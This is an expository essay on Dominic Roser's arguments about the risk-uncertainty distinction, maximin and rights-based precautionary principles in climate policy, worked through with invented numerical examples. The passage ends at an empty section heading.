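# Dominic Roser on risk, uncertainty and precaution, from climate policy to advanced AI

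## Risk, uncertainty and the precautionary principle in climate policy

Dominic Roser is a philosopher and economist. According to the University of Fribourg's *Dominic Roser* page, he works at its Interdisciplinary Institute of Ethics and Human Rights on the ethics of climate change, justice between generations, risk and human rights. The university's *Publications by Dominic Roser* includes the article "The Irrelevance of the Risk-Uncertainty Distinction" (2017) and the chapter "Don't Look Too Far: Rights as a Rationale for the Precautionary Principle" (2020), both on precaution. Roser and the philosopher Christian Seidel also wrote the textbook *Climate Justice: An Introduction* (2016), which has a chapter on uncertainty and the precautionary principle.

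The article and the chapter belong to a debate about how governments should act against harms whose likelihood nobody can state with confidence. Climate change is the usual example. The costs of cutting emissions start now, but the harm this averts depends on how the climate reacts and on what people build and burn over the coming decades. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty and Policy*, sees no sign that better instruments and models could remove all of this unpredictability. Many philosophers and economists have concluded that such decisions need a more cautious rule than the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits by their probabilities. Their argument usually starts from a distinction between risk and uncertainty.

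### Risk and uncertainty

In everyday speech a risk is a chance that something bad happens, but in decision theory a person decides under risk when they have probabilities for the possible outcomes, good or bad. They decide under uncertainty when they know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or none that are good enough. Someone who bets on a fair die decides under risk, as does a patient who weighs the chance of a wrong diagnosis in a cancer screening programme, since past screenings supply a frequency. The stock examples of uncertainty are a new type of virus and a military intervention, which supposedly have too many unique features for any past frequency to apply. Michael Aird discusses these examples in the forum post *Risk and uncertainty*, which criticises the distinction and quotes Roser's summary of it: "certainty has two opposites: risk and uncertainty". The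 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds a further category, ignorance, for people who cannot even list the possible outcomes.

Writers disagree about how good a probability must be for a decision to count as one under risk rather than uncertainty. Roser takes the classic statement of the distinction from a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who contrast known probabilities with those that are completely unknown or meaningless. Most real cases lie somewhere between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts partial knowledge as uncertainty, as when a forecaster can say only that the probability of rain lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and adds that people very rarely know a probability for certain. Hopster classes a decision as one under uncertainty if the probabilities that the evidence supports are imprecise or have low "epistemic credentials", Roser's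 term for how well grounded a probability or our access to it is. The choice of definition matters because, if having a probability means knowing it for certain, people hardly ever decide under risk outside games of chance.

The distinction is usually named after the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight proposed calling measurable uncertainty "risk" and keeping the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. He was writing about business and the source of an entrepreneur's profit, and the research institute AIER quotes his view that risk and uncertainty are "categorically different" in their effects on economic organization.

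Roser remarks in the 2017 article that the distinction between risk and uncertainty has a more varied history than people sometimes assume. The dispute over what Knight meant supports this. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that the usual reading of Knight is wrong. On their account, Knight thought, as most economists do now, that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief, and he used "uncertainty" for situations in which insurance markets collapse, either because insured people stop taking care or because mainly people at high risk buy cover. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, replied that Knight's distinction involves more than what can and cannot be insured. Knight's credit for the distinction is also open to question, since Fiorito and McCann, in *Risk, Uncertainty,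 and Entrepreneurial Profit*, find parallels to it in the textbook of Fred M. Taylor, an economist he admired.

If LeRoy and Singell are right, the economist usually cited on decisions without probabilities did not think people make such decisions. The distinction between risk and uncertainty could be sound even if he never drew it, but a school of probability theory also denies that people decide without probabilities. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that, for Bruno de Finetti, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, a person's probability for any event can be inferred from the odds at which they would bet on it, so the line between risk and uncertainty disappears.

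Whether climate policy is a case of risk or uncertainty is open to dispute. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, observes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, attaches probabilities to many of its projections, which would make this a case of risk. But most of these probabilities come from expert judgement and not directly from causal mechanisms, so anyone who distrusts subjective probabilities can reject them and still treat climate change as uncertain in the technical sense. Many economists take a similar view. *Alternative Types of Ambiguity and their Effects on Climate Change Regulation* reports wide agreement that most sources of climate uncertainty do not count as risk, and that the standard theory of rational choice needs changing to accommodate them.

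### The precautionary principle

Precautionary principles, of which there are many versions, call for action against possible serious harm before scientists have established the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they are motivated partly by past cases in which regulators repeatedly disregarded early warnings because nobody had yet proved a causal link, for example between asbestos and lung disease. The proof often arrived too late to prevent severe damage.

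The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, states are to apply a "precautionary approach" as far as their capabilities allow. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. GDRC's *The Rio Declaration* describes this as the first global codification of the approach. The United Nations climate convention of the same year contains a very similar sentence.

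This demand is modest because it rules out only one argument for delay. A government can still postpone action because the measures cost too much, or because the damage would be slight and reversible, without violating it. A group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further. They wrote that people should take precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even without full scientific proof of cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. Neither text gives a figure for how plausible a threat must be or how much a society should spend on averting it.

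Neither text mentions probabilities. A scientist who puts the chance of some damage at 60 per cent has a probability but lacks full certainty, so the Rio wording covers both risk and uncertainty as decision theory defines them. Philosophers later tied the principle to the absence of probabilities when they tried to turn it into a rule precise enough for choosing policies.

### Expected value and maximin

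The ordinary rule for decisions under risk is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The maximin rule, which does not use probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

An invented example shows how much the two rules can differ. A government can choose a strong or a weak climate policy, and warming will turn out either mild or severe. The numbers are total costs in an arbitrary unit.

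| | Mild warming | Severe warming |
|---|---|---|
| Strong policy | 10 | 10 |
| Weak policy | 0 | 100 |

If the probability of severe warming is *p*, the expected cost of the weak policy is (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 100, which is 100*p*. The strong policy costs 10 whatever happens. So a government that goes by expected value chooses the strong policy only if 100*p* is more than 10, that is, if severe warming is more than 10 per cent likely. At 5 per cent, the weak policy has an expected cost of 5, so the government chooses it. At 20 per cent, its expected cost rises to 20, so the government chooses the strong policy.

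A government that follows maximin compares the worst-case costs, 10 and 100, and chooses the strong policy without needing to know *p*. It would make the same choice whether the chance of severe warming were one in two or one in a million, although at one in a million the expected cost of the weak policy is only 0.0001.

Maximin is appealing because it requires no probabilities and not even exact costs, only a ranking of outcomes. But this means it ignores how likely the worst outcome is and how much the options differ. If the cost of the strong policy rose from 10 to 99, maximin would still favour it, although by expected value it would be worth having only if severe warming were more than 99 per cent likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which maximin favours an option worth 7 or 6 over one worth 15 or 5, and comments that this would arguably be absurd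 if the bad scenario had a probability of only 0.01.

In a choice this simple, the government can apply expected value without knowing *p* exactly. It only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 10 per cent. An estimate of 20 to 40 per cent is therefore precise enough, but an estimate of 5 to 30 per cent is not, because *p* could still be on either side of the threshold.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

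Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, accepted in a 2006 article that maximin is a poor general rule and asked when it is a good one. The answer came from John Rawls, the political philosopher who had used maximin for a very particular choice: people agree on principles of justice without knowing who they will be in the society they are founding. Gardiner took over Rawls's conditions and added one about realism. In the encyclopedia's account there are four:

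1. The decision-makers cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are so insecure that they must sharply discount them.
2. They care little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are in some adequate sense "realistic".

*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, which applies the proposal to medicine, stresses that the conditions must all hold together. In the invented example, a government with solid evidence that severe warming has a one in a thousand chance would fail the first condition and so should not use maximin. If it did, it would pay 10 to avoid an expected cost of 0.1.

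Maximin hardly works without the realism condition, also called the de minimis requirement. In a passage that *Risk and uncertainty* quotes, Roser points out that if "possible" is taken literally, the worst possible result of every climate policy now under discussion seems to include human extinction. Both rows of the table would then have the same worst case, and maximin would give no reason to choose one over the other. Defenders of precaution agree that some such filter is needed. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". Hopster uses it to set aside the fear that 5G telephone networks damage health, because no credible science supports that fear, even though the feared harm is enormous.

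The second condition has drawn more criticism. In Gardiner's account of the dispute, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it threatens to confine the principle to trivial cases, and that it does not fit global warming anyway, since cutting emissions costs a great deal of money and people do care about that. Gardiner replies that it depends on what the money would have bought. If a society could rule out catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by getting its luxury goods two years later, the cost might be huge in dollars and still matter little by comparison. That seems right, but it rests on an assumption about what climate policy costs and who pays, and Gardiner grants that the condition needs substantial further work in ethics.

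Gardiner also claims that the restricted principle matches what people already think about clear cases, such as buying insurance. Thalos disputes this in *There is no core to precaution*, using precautionary practices in navigation as counterexamples. Thalos argues that these practices vary too much for any single decision rule to capture them.

Another worry is that the first condition, the lack of probabilities, may add little to the case for caution. Suppose that the second and third conditions hold in full, so that the government barely minds the cost of the strong policy and severe warming would be intolerable. Then the table's figures of 10 and 100 misstate the stakes, and figures like 1 and 10,000 would be more accurate. With these figures, which are also invented, expected value favours the strong policy if the chance of severe warming is above one in ten thousand. Most of the caution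 then comes from how bad the outcomes are. The lack of probabilities matters only for threats less likely than one in ten thousand, and the realism condition may already have excluded some of those.

A lack of probabilities is also not enough to justify judging policies by their worst outcomes alone, as maximin does, because other rules work without probabilities too. Under minimax regret, one works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. In the original table, the strong policy can leave the government at most 10 worse off than the alternative would have, and the weak policy 90, so both rules favour the strong policy. If the strong policy cost 60, its largest possible regret would be 60, compared with 40 for the weak policy. Minimax regret would then favour the weak policy, while maximin would still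 favour the strong one.

Still, the idea that uncertainty strengthens the case for action is influential in climate ethics and economics. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, Shue argues that people ought to act now where massive losses are possible, their likelihood passes a threshold and prevention does not cost too much, especially because this may be the last opportunity. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (2026) reaches a related result by calculation, finding that policymakers who allow for the possibility that their climate models are wrong should choose smaller carbon budgets.

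*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two defences of such caution. The first holds that people who lack sharp probabilities should decide as if the odds were against them. The second holds that bad outcomes deserve extra weight whether or not sharp probabilities are available. Gardiner's first condition belongs with the first defence. Roser rejects that defence, but the Delft ethicist Sabine Roeser (2017) reports in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* that he still thinks people should follow their precautionary intuitions.

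## Why Roser holds that the distinction makes no practical difference

Gardiner's first condition allows maximin only when decision-makers lack probabilities or have reason to distrust them. In the 2017 article, Roser argues that this condition makes no practical difference, whatever "having" a probability means. If even a poorly grounded probability counts, policymakers almost always have one. If only well-grounded probabilities count, policymakers often lack them, and climate policy is a case of uncertainty. Even then, Roser argues, they should decide by the best probabilities available. Policymakers should therefore use probabilities in both cases, so a precautionary principle cannot rest on the lack of them.

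### Three kinds of probability

Roser distinguishes objective, epistemic and subjective probability. An urn made famous by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, which Roser discusses, can illustrate the difference. It holds 100 balls, some red and some black, in an unknown ratio. Suppose 30 are red. The objective probability of drawing red is then 0.3, whatever anyone believes. The epistemic probability depends on the evidence, and someone with no more reason to expect red than black would naturally put it at 0.5. The subjective probability is that person's actual degree of belief, which might be 0.8 if red is their lucky colour.

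So whether this person has a probability depends on which kind of probability is meant. They do not know the objective probability, but they have a degree of belief and at least a little evidence.

### Which kind should guide a decision

Roser holds that only epistemic and subjective probabilities matter for policy, because a principle that guides action has to tell people what to do given the information they have. Mintz-Woo (2016), in *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, gives a case that supports this. A student called Tamara mixes two chemicals that always explode when combined, so the objective probability of an explosion is 1. If she copied the instructions from a reliable textbook, she is less to blame than if she knew she had taken notes carelessly. The objective probability is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference in blame.

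Subjective probability alone is not enough. A minister who is simply sure that warming will be harmless has a subjective probability of harm near zero, and a rule based on that number would never require the minister to act. Roser avoids this problem by assuming that people ought to match their degrees of belief to the evidence, so his argument relies mainly on epistemic probability.

Roser adds that if objective probability were the relevant kind but did not exist, people would never have probabilities and the distinction would again be useless. This leaves out the possibility that objective probabilities exist and that people know them for dice but not for ice sheets. Some real decisions would then involve risk and others uncertainty, so Roser does need the claim that objective probabilities are not the kind that should guide action.

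### Whether some evidence is always at hand

Roser next claims that people almost always have epistemic and subjective probabilities, because they almost always have some evidence. His examples for climate change, which Hopster quotes, include background knowledge about how stable natural systems are under human influence, the record of science in forecasting long-term trends, the probabilities in IPCC reports, and even the tone of voice in which scientists talk about the dangers.

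Some of this evidence is very weak, but weak evidence can still rule things out. *Risk and uncertainty* gives the example of a new virus, which anyone would think more likely to kill between zero and a million people than to kill over a trillion, more than the population of the Earth. The post also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose best forecasters could distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Many clever people had told Tetlock that such events are too unusual to be given probabilities. But the forecasts looked only a few years ahead, so they are little evidence of how well people can estimate probabilities for sea levels in 2100.

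People can also judge one outcome more likely than another without having a probability for either. Hopster partly addresses this by allowing probabilities to be ranges. He agrees with Roser that some probability is always available where people can identify a realistic threat, because the evidence that makes the threat realistic also supports a probability, even if only an imprecise one. But he still classes decisions based on imprecise probabilities as decisions under uncertainty.

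Ellsberg's urn raises a similar difficulty for subjective probability. Many people would rather bet on an urn that they know holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix of red and black, whichever colour wins. They therefore seem to give red a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn when betting on red, and to do the same for black when betting on black. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so no single subjective probability explains both choices. Roser's claim that people rarely have no probabilities at all is well supported, but less so if having a probability means having a definite number.

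Philosophers called possibilists reject this step for much of climate science because they think climate models show what could happen but not how probable it is. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, argues that scientists usually cannot tell how far a model's past successes support its predictions, because the models are the main tool for judging this. One example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. Models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only with about ten times the inflow of fresh water that, by the best estimates, caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how much this flaw distorted the predictions, and agreement among the models would not be reassuring if they all shared it.

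Katzav also argues that a low probability misrepresents near-ignorance. Scientists can give a low probability to a supervolcanic eruption by 2100 because they know such eruptions are rare. They do not yet know whether the collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs could add substantially to sea levels by then, and the evidence is limited and conflicting. Giving both the same low probability would hide this difference. Katzav prefers possibility theory, which gives each claim a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. The degree for "A or B" is the larger of the degrees for A and B, whereas the probabilities of two incompatible outcomes add up. Two incompatible outcomes can therefore both have degree 1, and a tenth model that agrees with nine others makes their prediction no more possible.

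Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, sees too little reason to adopt possibilism. According to Katzav, Dethier replies that an idealised model may still be the best one available, which is close to Roser's view. Katzav answers that it would be irresponsible to use an assessment that leaves out a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, even if it were the only one available, and that scientists would have to develop a better one.

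That is a good reason not to take probabilities directly from the models. But epistemic probability, as Roser understands it, depends on all the evidence, including the evidence that the models handle ocean currents badly. He could also describe the contrast between volcanoes and ice cliffs as one between two similar probabilities, one of which is far better grounded. This does not settle the matter, because Katzav has the same doubts about estimates that rely more on data than on models, since nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain the data. Yet he accepts that people rank some possibilities as more remote than others, and it is hard to see what "remote" means here if it has nothing to do with likelihood.

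### Why poorly grounded probabilities should still count

Roser accepts that climate policy is a case of uncertainty if only well-grounded probabilities count. But he argues that policymakers should not therefore ignore the poorer probabilities, because that would waste information. In a passage that *Risk and uncertainty* quotes, he compares ignoring them to a visually impaired pilot closing her eyes instead of using what she can still see.

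But a pilot with reliable instruments might do well to ignore her eyes, so the comparison works only if no rule that does without probabilities is as reliable as those instruments. Roser considers three candidate rules, the most prominent being maximin.

Another is the principle of indifference, which treats all possible outcomes as equally probable. Roser mentions a 2001 article in *Science* that did this with emission scenarios because the IPCC had declined to give probabilities. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If an urn might also hold yellow balls, red has a probability of one half when the outcomes are red and not red, but one third when each colour is a separate outcome. Katzav reports the same problem with estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases. The problem also casts doubt on the figure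 of 0.5 for Ellsberg's urn, which relies on the same kind of reasoning. Roser would need other evidence for that figure, such as who filled the urn and why. Without it, the urn may be one of the exceptions that his "almost always" allows for.

The remaining candidate is a rule to avoid options that lack probabilities. Many people choose an urn in which half the tickets win over one with an unknown share of winning tickets, and Roser thinks this is hardly irrational. But the rule also requires choosing the first urn when only 1 per cent of its tickets win, and people may well resist it in that case. He finds no justification for following the rule, even when half the tickets win.

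People can also use the poor grounding of a probability to argue against caution. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* describes the view that people may treat a low probability as zero if it reflects their uncertainty about what the world is like. A government that did this would ignore the poorly understood disasters that precautionary principles are meant to address. Since the same lack of knowledge can seem to justify both extreme caution and none, it is a weak reason for either.

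Hopster accepts that decision-makers have probabilities of some kind but doubts that cost-benefit analysis, which weighs costs and benefits by their probabilities, can use them. If analysts include a catastrophe whose probability is very unclear, the result is too unclear to guide policy, and if they leave it out, they ignore something that matters. A best guess gives a definite but falsely precise answer. Hopster quotes the philosopher John Broome, who argues that people should assign probabilities as well as they can and that a lack of firm ones is no reason to abandon expected value. Hopster agrees that people should do their best but thinks this is not good enough to make cost-benefit analysis practicable.

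Who is right depends on the case. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, compares the tens of millions of deaths that climate change is likely to cause with an unlikely catastrophe that kills billions. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in a hundred, its expected death toll is also in the tens of millions, so it does not dominate the calculation. But extinction within the next few thousand years would also prevent tens of trillions of people from existing. Broome thinks that if this is bad, it might dominate the calculation.

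One can run the same arithmetic with a much vaguer probability. Hopster imagines a catastrophe whose probability lies somewhere between 0.001 and 10 per cent. If it would kill five billion people, the expected number of deaths is between 50,000 and 500 million. That could be far below or far above the tens of millions of likely deaths, so, as Hopster says, the calculation gives no answer. If ten trillion missing lives also count as losses, the expected loss from them alone is between 100 million and one trillion. That exceeds the likely deaths across the whole range, so the vagueness of the probability no longer matters. The comparison then depends on whether it is bad that people never come to exist, which is a question about value.

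Hopster recommends treating the upper end of such a range, here 10 per cent, as the realistic worst case. But this rule also uses a probability. Hopster mainly disagrees with cost-benefit analysis, which Roser also rejects if it does not properly account for rights.

Others have proposed different ways to decide when probabilities are poor. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2022), in *Environmental decision-making under uncertainty*, adapt the "confidence approach" to extreme events such as hurricanes. On this approach, decision-makers demand more confidence in their probabilities when more is at stake, and so consider a wider range of them. How well supported a probability is then affects the decision, although no sharp line separates risk from uncertainty. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, goes further and warns that the quest for predictions can be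 counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. He favours robust decision-making, which examines policies across many scenarios to improve decisions rather than predictions. Neither proposal undermines Roser's case against a sharp distinction, but both suggest that the quality of a probability can matter in practice.

### The objection from realistic outcomes

Maximin depends on the realism condition, and Roser argues that an outcome is realistic when the available evidence gives it at least some minimal support, which means that it has at least some minimal probability. So people who can tell which outcomes are realistic already have some probabilities, even though they turned to maximin for lack of them. The evidence they use to separate realistic from unrealistic outcomes surely also indicates something about how likely the outcomes in each group are, and maximin arbitrarily ignores this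 information.

An example from Buchak's *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) can show what goes wrong, although she uses it for a different purpose. An industrious policy allows any level of emissions, and a precautionary policy limits them. The table gives the value of each outcome for future people, with its probability in brackets.

| | Warming of 6 degrees | No noticeable warming |
|---|---|---|
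| Industrious policy | −10,000 (5%) | 500 (95%) |
| Precautionary policy | −10,000 (1%) | 0 (99%) |

If every outcome in the table counts as realistic, both policies have the same worst case and maximin favours neither. If an outcome needs a probability of at least 2 per cent to count as realistic, the catastrophe no longer counts against the precautionary policy, and maximin favours that policy. If the threshold is 6 per cent, the catastrophe no longer counts against either policy, and maximin favours the industrious one. The choice depends entirely on the threshold, and Roser complains that there are few criteria for setting it.

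Hopster replies that the line between realistic and unrealistic threats is reasonable even if vague, since there are clear cases on both sides. He also denies that applying a precautionary principle means ignoring further evidence. In his version, graver threats require less evidence once they have passed the threshold, and the measures should match both the plausibility and the severity of the threat. This is a good defence of his own principle, but it does not help maximin, under which plausibility makes no difference after the threshold.

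Possibilists can dispute an earlier step, which equates "realistic" with "not highly improbable". Katzav counts an outcome as possible, roughly, if something like the actual circumstances and the laws of nature could bring it about. This test sets no minimum probability. But it would therefore admit some extremely unlikely outcomes, such as a giant asteroid strike next year, and maximin would give these as much weight as far likelier ones. Possibilists would need to judge likelihood to exclude them.

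The philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer accepts Roser's complaint about discarded evidence but not his use of epistemic probabilities. She replaces his "probability judgements" with "comparisons of likelihood". She thinks information should not become irrelevant just because it is too thin for reliable probabilities. She therefore prefers an approach, based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Steel, that can rank the evidence for a threat without numbers. A merely hypothetical harm ranks lowest. A harm ranks higher if a scientifically established type of mechanism could cause it, and higher still if a known mechanism already at work is likely to cause it.

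Her position shows that the objection to maximin does not depend on Roser's claim that people almost always have probabilities. Comparisons of likelihood are enough to show that maximin wastes evidence, but not to calculate an expected value. If people have only comparisons, the lack of numbers still limits which decision rules they can use.

Roser concedes that promoting a rule such as maximin might have good effects in the real world, because people handle probabilities badly and scientists and policymakers can misunderstand each other. Maximin would then be a rule of thumb, useful because people accept it, and would not explain why precaution is right. This concession is larger than it may seem, because a government that adopted the rule would in practice have to ask whether it faced risk or uncertainty.

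### Using probabilities without maximising expected value

Roser separates the question of whether people have probabilities from how they should use them. He favours relying on probabilities but rejects expected utility theory, at least as a formulation of a morality that maximises good consequences without properly incorporating rights.

Buchak's proposal shows that the two questions really are separate. She argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, even when they agree on every value and probability. For a policy with a bad and a good outcome, where *p* is the probability of the good one, the expected value is

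bad + *p* × (good − bad).

Buchak replaces *p* with a function *r*(*p*), which expresses an attitude to risk:

bad + *r*(*p*) × (good − bad).

If *r*(*p*) is smaller than *p*, the chance of doing better counts for less and the bad outcome for more. In the example above, the industrious policy has the higher expected value, at −25 against −100 for the precautionary policy. Buchak also considers a cautious person for whom *r*(*p*) is *p* to the power of 2.5. This person gives the worst 5 per cent of outcomes about 12 per cent of the weight. The industrious policy then scores about −764 and the precautionary policy about −248, so the ranking reverses although no probability has changed.

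Buchak thinks both attitudes to risk are reasonable, but people who choose for others should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude unless they know how those others feel about risk. Nobody knows how future people feel about risk, so climate policy should be very cautious on their behalf. She considers maximin unreasonable because it gives all the weight to the worst outcome. Under her rule, a large enough benefit in the better scenarios can still justify a risk.

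Buchak's rule still requires probabilities. If the precautionary policy has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, it has the higher expected value only when the industrious policy's chance is above about 5.7 per cent. For the cautious person, the threshold is about 2.9 per cent. An estimate of 3 to 10 per cent would settle the choice for the cautious person but not for someone who goes by expected value. An estimate of 1 to 10 per cent would not settle it for either of them. Buchak leaves open exactly how a group should decide when probabilities are imprecise.

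## Rights as a reason for precaution

If a lack of probabilities gives no special reason for caution, precaution needs another justification. In his 2020 chapter, "Don't Look Too Far: Rights as a Rationale for the Precautionary Principle", Roser looks for one in people's rights. He rejects two more familiar grounds, irreversible damage and catastrophic damage, in passages that Rechnitzer quotes. She draws on the chapter for her own precautionary principle.

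### Irreversible and catastrophic damage

The Rio Declaration singles out damage that is serious or irreversible. Roser objects that irreversible loss is common and that people often have good reasons to accept it. Heritage conservation, for example, does not protect every building. He concludes that special caution about irreversible losses "needs further argument". Rechnitzer adds that some lost goods have equally good substitutes, and that some threats call for precaution even though the harm is reversible.

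One such argument comes from economics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has extra value when decision-makers may learn more later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing a forest would bring in 20. If left standing, the forest is equally likely to prove worth 30 or 0, and researchers will know which in a year. Its expected value is 15, so clearing it now looks better. But a government that waits can keep the forest if it is worth 30 and clear it if it is worth nothing, which yields 25 on average. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay costs less than 5. This is a reason for caution about irreversible choices, but it does not support a separate rule, because it comes from an ordinary expected value calculation and a high enough cost can outweigh it.

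Roser objects to a separate rule for catastrophes because damage is a matter of degree. Very large damage is a reason for very great concern, but he sees no reason why the response should change in kind once damage passes some point called "catastrophic", so he calls the rule "ad hoc". He illustrates the problem by comparing two policies. The table adds invented numbers to his comparison.

| | Chance of catastrophe (−1000) | Value otherwise | Expected value |
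|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1% | +100 | 89 |
| Policy B | 0.5% | −50 | −54.75 |

Someone who only minimises the chance of catastrophe would choose B, although B is almost certain to do substantial damage and A is almost certain to do a lot of good. The two policies would have the same expected value only if the catastrophe were about thirty times worse, at −29,750. Giving the worst outcomes extra weight need not favour B either. The cautious person in Buchak's example weights them this way and would score A at about 73 and B at about −62.

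Few people defend a rule as crude as this. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, describe the usual version, which forbids risking a catastrophe only if people can avoid it at relatively low cost. That version would not require Policy B, which is not cheap. Roser's comparison refutes only the crude rule, but his question about why a special rule should apply only once the possible harm is catastrophic applies to both versions.

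### Rights as thresholds

In a 2009 paper on discounting, the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight, Roser describes rights in terms of a threshold. Rechnitzer quotes him as writing that keeping other people from falling below the threshold has "very high (or absolute) importance", while benefiting them above it has very low or no importance. On this view, a society that owes its members enough clean water to live on does not owe them swimming pools.

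This threshold is less arbitrary than a threshold for catastrophes because it marks what each person can claim from others, regardless of the total damage. It also explains why imposing a risk on someone else is worse than taking the same risk oneself. Rechnitzer points out that people can waive their own rights but not those of others. For example, a mountaineer may accept a 1 per cent chance of death for a view, but may not impose that chance on a stranger.

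Rights could also help settle some of the questions that Gardiner left to ethics. If the guaranteed minimum in his conditions for maximin is what people have a right to, gains above it matter little because nobody has a claim to them, and outcomes below it are unacceptable because they deprive people of something others owe them. This argument extends Roser's account and does not require Gardiner's first condition, the lack of probabilities.

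But appealing to rights does not automatically give a better answer when comparing A and B. If the −50 under policy B means that thousands of people lose their drinking water, B is almost certain to violate rights, and a rights-based rule favours A. If the −50 is only lost income among the well-off, while the catastrophe would kill people, only the catastrophe violates rights. A rule that gives rights absolute importance would then pick B, the choice that was supposed to discredit the rule about catastrophes. Roser could say that the choice now has a rationale. He could also give rights "very high" rather than absolute importance, which would allow a large enough benefit to outweigh a small enough risk to rights.

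The political philosopher Simon Caney had already made a rights-based case for strict climate policy in 2009. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, unchecked warming could lead to grave human rights violations, while cutting emissions would violate nobody's human rights if the affluent paid for it. The affluent would also get nearly all the benefits of continuing as before, while the poor would bear most of the danger. The general principle is that people must avoid any plausible rights violation, however unlikely, if they have an alternative without one. The point about who benefits and who is in danger is persuasive, but treating every plausible violation as if it were certain ignores evidence about how likely it is, as maximin does. Anyone who accepts Roser's 2017 article therefore needs a different version of the argument.

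Most of the people whom warming threatens are not yet born, and it is unclear how they can have rights now. Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, argues that our present duties do not depend on this. Future people will have rights once they are born, present emissions can affect whether they get the food and water they will be entitled to, and a duty always comes before the harm it is meant to prevent. Herrler finds similar reasoning in a 2021 ruling of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the state can have a duty to protect future generations even though unborn people do not hold fundamental rights. The argument works for people who will live in a hotter world, but it does not obviously cover people who would never exist because humanity had died out, and their absence might dominate Broome's calculation.

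### Rechnitzer's rights-based principle

Rechnitzer starts from a version of maximin for cases in which no gain could make up for the worst outcomes. The rule does not identify these outcomes, so she looks for a kind of harm that deserves lexical priority, meaning no amount of other benefit can outweigh it. Giving the environment this priority would have awkward results. For example, it might have counted against reinforcing the levees before Hurricane Katrina, because levees disturb the natural movement of sediment. She chooses rights because they also cover most of the threats to health and the environment that call for precaution.

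She then gives up maximin, partly because of Roser's 2017 objection that it discards evidence, and combines the priority of rights with Steel's approach. The resulting principle has three parts:

1. Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when rights are under threat.
2. Decision-makers specify which rights violation they want to prevent, how strong the evidence for the threat must be, and which precaution to take.
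3. The precaution must not fail the same test that it is supposed to answer, and among the measures that pass, decision-makers choose the cheapest.

Decision-makers set the standard of evidence by choosing the least demanding one that still gives consistent advice. Suppose regulators are considering a ban on a pesticide that may poison farm workers. If a bare possibility of harm is enough, the principle both supports and opposes the ban, since a ban could conceivably cause a famine. If the regulators require a known mechanism of harm, and only the poisoning has one, the principle consistently supports the ban. The standard of evidence depends on the available measures, which avoids the fixed cut-off for realistic outcomes that Roser criticised.

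Rechnitzer tests the principle on two cases modelled on the history of asbestos. In the first, manufacturers have used asbestos for about 15 years, and reports link it to lung disease, but nobody has studied the link systematically. Both a ban and strict regulation combined with research would protect the workers' rights, so the principle requires regulation, which is cheaper. In the second case, 30 years later, scientists accept that asbestos dust causes asbestosis and suspect that it causes cancer. Now only a ban gives enough protection, so the principle requires one despite the cost. Rights-based maximin also requires the ban in the second case, but it doesn't settle the choice between the ban and regulation in the first.

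These verdicts are sensible, but Rechnitzer obtains them by assuming a suitable background theory of rights that specifies which exposures wrong the workers. She also grants that Steel's original version may suit public policy better. Steel defends precaution by pointing to regulators' long record of acting too late, an argument that people with very different moral views can accept. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, explicitly defend a political rather than moral conception of the principle. Rechnitzer replies to Steel that a record of past failures cannot explain why people should take precautions where no such record exists, but rights can.

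### Whether rights forbid every risk

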